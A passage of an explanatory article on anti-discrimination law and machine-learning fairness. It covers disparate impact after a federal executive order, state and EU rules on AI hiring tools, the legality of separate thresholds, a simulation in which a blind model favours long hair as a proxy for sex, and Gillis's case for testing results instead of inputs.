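On this reading, unequal results matter only as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. *Griggs* fits this argument poorly, because the lower courts had found no such intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of it. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

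Former leaders of the agencies reject the opinion. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that decades of Supreme Court decisions have treated the two doctrines as compatible. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined.

Neither the order nor the opinion repeals the 1991 statute. Workers can still bring their own disparate-impact cases, and the courts don't have to accept the Justice Department's reading. But the National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The OPM, which manages the federal civil service, has already removed them from its hiring rules. It kept the requirement that hiring practices be job related, whether or not their results differ between groups.

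The data for the first step may become scarcer too. The EEOC (2026) has proposed ending the reports in which large employers count their staff by race and sex. Selection rates could never be calculated from these reports, because they cover employees rather than applicants, but they helped identify where to investigate. For now, employers have to keep applicant records. According to DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, the White House approved the guidelines' record-keeping requirements in June, without changes, until June 2029.

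### States and the European Union

Some states have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that results in discrimination against a protected group, whatever the intent. It also restricts an input, by barring employers from using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group. Under California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant evidence in a discrimination case. The executive order tells the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, so these laws may face a challenge.

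European Union law has a similar pair of doctrines. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination, as the EU's 2000 directive on race defines it, occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. Such a practice is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by means that are "appropriate and necessary", which is a much stricter test than whether it is rational or helpful. EU law has no fixed ratio like four-fifths, so a court must decide whether a disadvantage is large enough.

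The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring and credit scoring. Developers must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Act names no fairness measure. It also lets them process sensitive data, such as race, when they can't detect or correct bias without it. EU privacy law otherwise restricts such data, and an oblivious test needs the sensitive attribute A. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

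### Are separate thresholds legal?

Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden American employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Federal credit rules generally bar lenders from considering race when they evaluate applicants, apart from special programmes for disadvantaged borrowers. The race-specific thresholds that Hardt and colleagues calculated are therefore mostly useful for measuring what each criterion would cost a lender.

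Courts have been more tolerant in other settings. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a COMPAS score that used sex as an input, because doing so made the predictions more accurate.

Adjusting results after the fact is legally risky even without a formal cut-off for each group. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

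A developer might try to avoid the problem by using A only during training, so that the finished model is blind to it. Lipton and colleagues note that this resembles designing a fair test before anyone takes it, which fits the ruling in *Ricci*. The Office of Legal Counsel, however, considers even a race-neutral step to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. In June 2026, the EEOC also withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns employers that they can no longer cite good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defence.

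### Hiring by hair length

The blind approach can also produce strange decisions. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates whose past hiring had depended only on work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring.

| | Ordinary model | Blind model trained to equalise hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Women's hiring rate ÷ men's | 0.26 | 1.05 |
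| Accuracy | 96% | 74% |

The second model didn't take sex as an input, and it closed the gap by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years' experience lost jobs because their hair was short, while some men with too little experience gained them because theirs was long. The model would easily pass the four-fifths rule, and a reviewer who checked only that sex wasn't an input would also approve it.

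Features less obvious than hair length can also act as proxies for sex. Lipton and colleagues repeated the experiment with data on about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science, after changing a quarter of the admitted women to rejections to imitate past bias. Although the other features only weakly indicated applicants' sex, the blind model rejected 43 applicants whom an ordinary model would have admitted, including five women whose records looked more like men's.

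Separate thresholds avoid this. An employer that sets a threshold for each sex can hire the most experienced women and the most experienced men, regardless of their hair. On the admissions data, separate thresholds brought women's admission rate almost level with men's and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with the blind model. With the blind model, the ratio of women's admission rate to men's never rose above 0.776. Separate thresholds treat individuals more sensibly, but they are also the method that Title VII most clearly forbids.

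### Should the law test inputs or results?

The legal scholar Talia Gillis argues in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) that fair-lending law relies too much on controlling what goes into a decision. That made some sense when a loan officer used a few familiar facts. But a machine-learning model can infer race from many ordinary features, so a list of banned inputs would never be complete. Removing an input also leaves in place other features that reflect past discrimination.

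Gillis proposes that regulators test results instead. Before a lender used a new pricing model, a regulator would run it on a fixed set of borrowers and compare the prices it gave to different groups. The regulator would check whether borrowers who are alike in relevant respects pay different prices, and whether the model widens the gaps compared with a baseline, such as the lender's previous method.

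The baseline lets the regulator see a change that a single table can't show. If the redlining bank replaced a bank that scored applicants individually, the gap in approval rates would grow from 18 percentage points to 60. Gillis's proposal isn't wholly oblivious, though, because the regulator must be able to run the model, and comparing similar borrowers requires knowing their features and deciding which features count.

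Others hold that discrimination is wrong because of the reasons behind it. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, reviews six accounts of why discrimination is wrong. On one account, it is wrong because the decision-maker is prejudiced and regards a group as inferior. On another, it is wrong because the decision demeans the group, whatever the decision-maker believes. An employer that despises women wrongs the women it rejects even if it hires both sexes at equal rates, and a test of results would not detect that wrong. Conversely, an employer that needs accountants with a particular qualification may hire fewer people from one group without prejudice or contempt.

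But not every account in the chapter is about inputs or motives. One holds that a decision is wrong if it compounds an earlier injustice, for example by refusing people because of a disadvantage that past discrimination caused. On this account, a decision can be wrong even if the feature it uses is relevant, the prediction is accurate and the decision-maker bears no ill will. Applying the account requires knowing how people came to have their features, and that information isn't in a list of inputs or a table of results.

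A test of intent is poorly suited to machine learning, because a model has no motives and its developers may not know which patterns it relies on. No one has shown that anyone meant the hospital tool to disadvantage black patients, and predicting costs could count as "helpful" for a business purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues found the harm by comparing results.

The hair-length model is the best argument against looking only at results, since its overall hiring rates for men and women are nearly equal. Gillis's comparison of similar people would do better, because it would show that women get jobs more often than men with the same experience. But to find the experienced women who lost out, a regulator would have to compare women with each other and think to look at their hair length.
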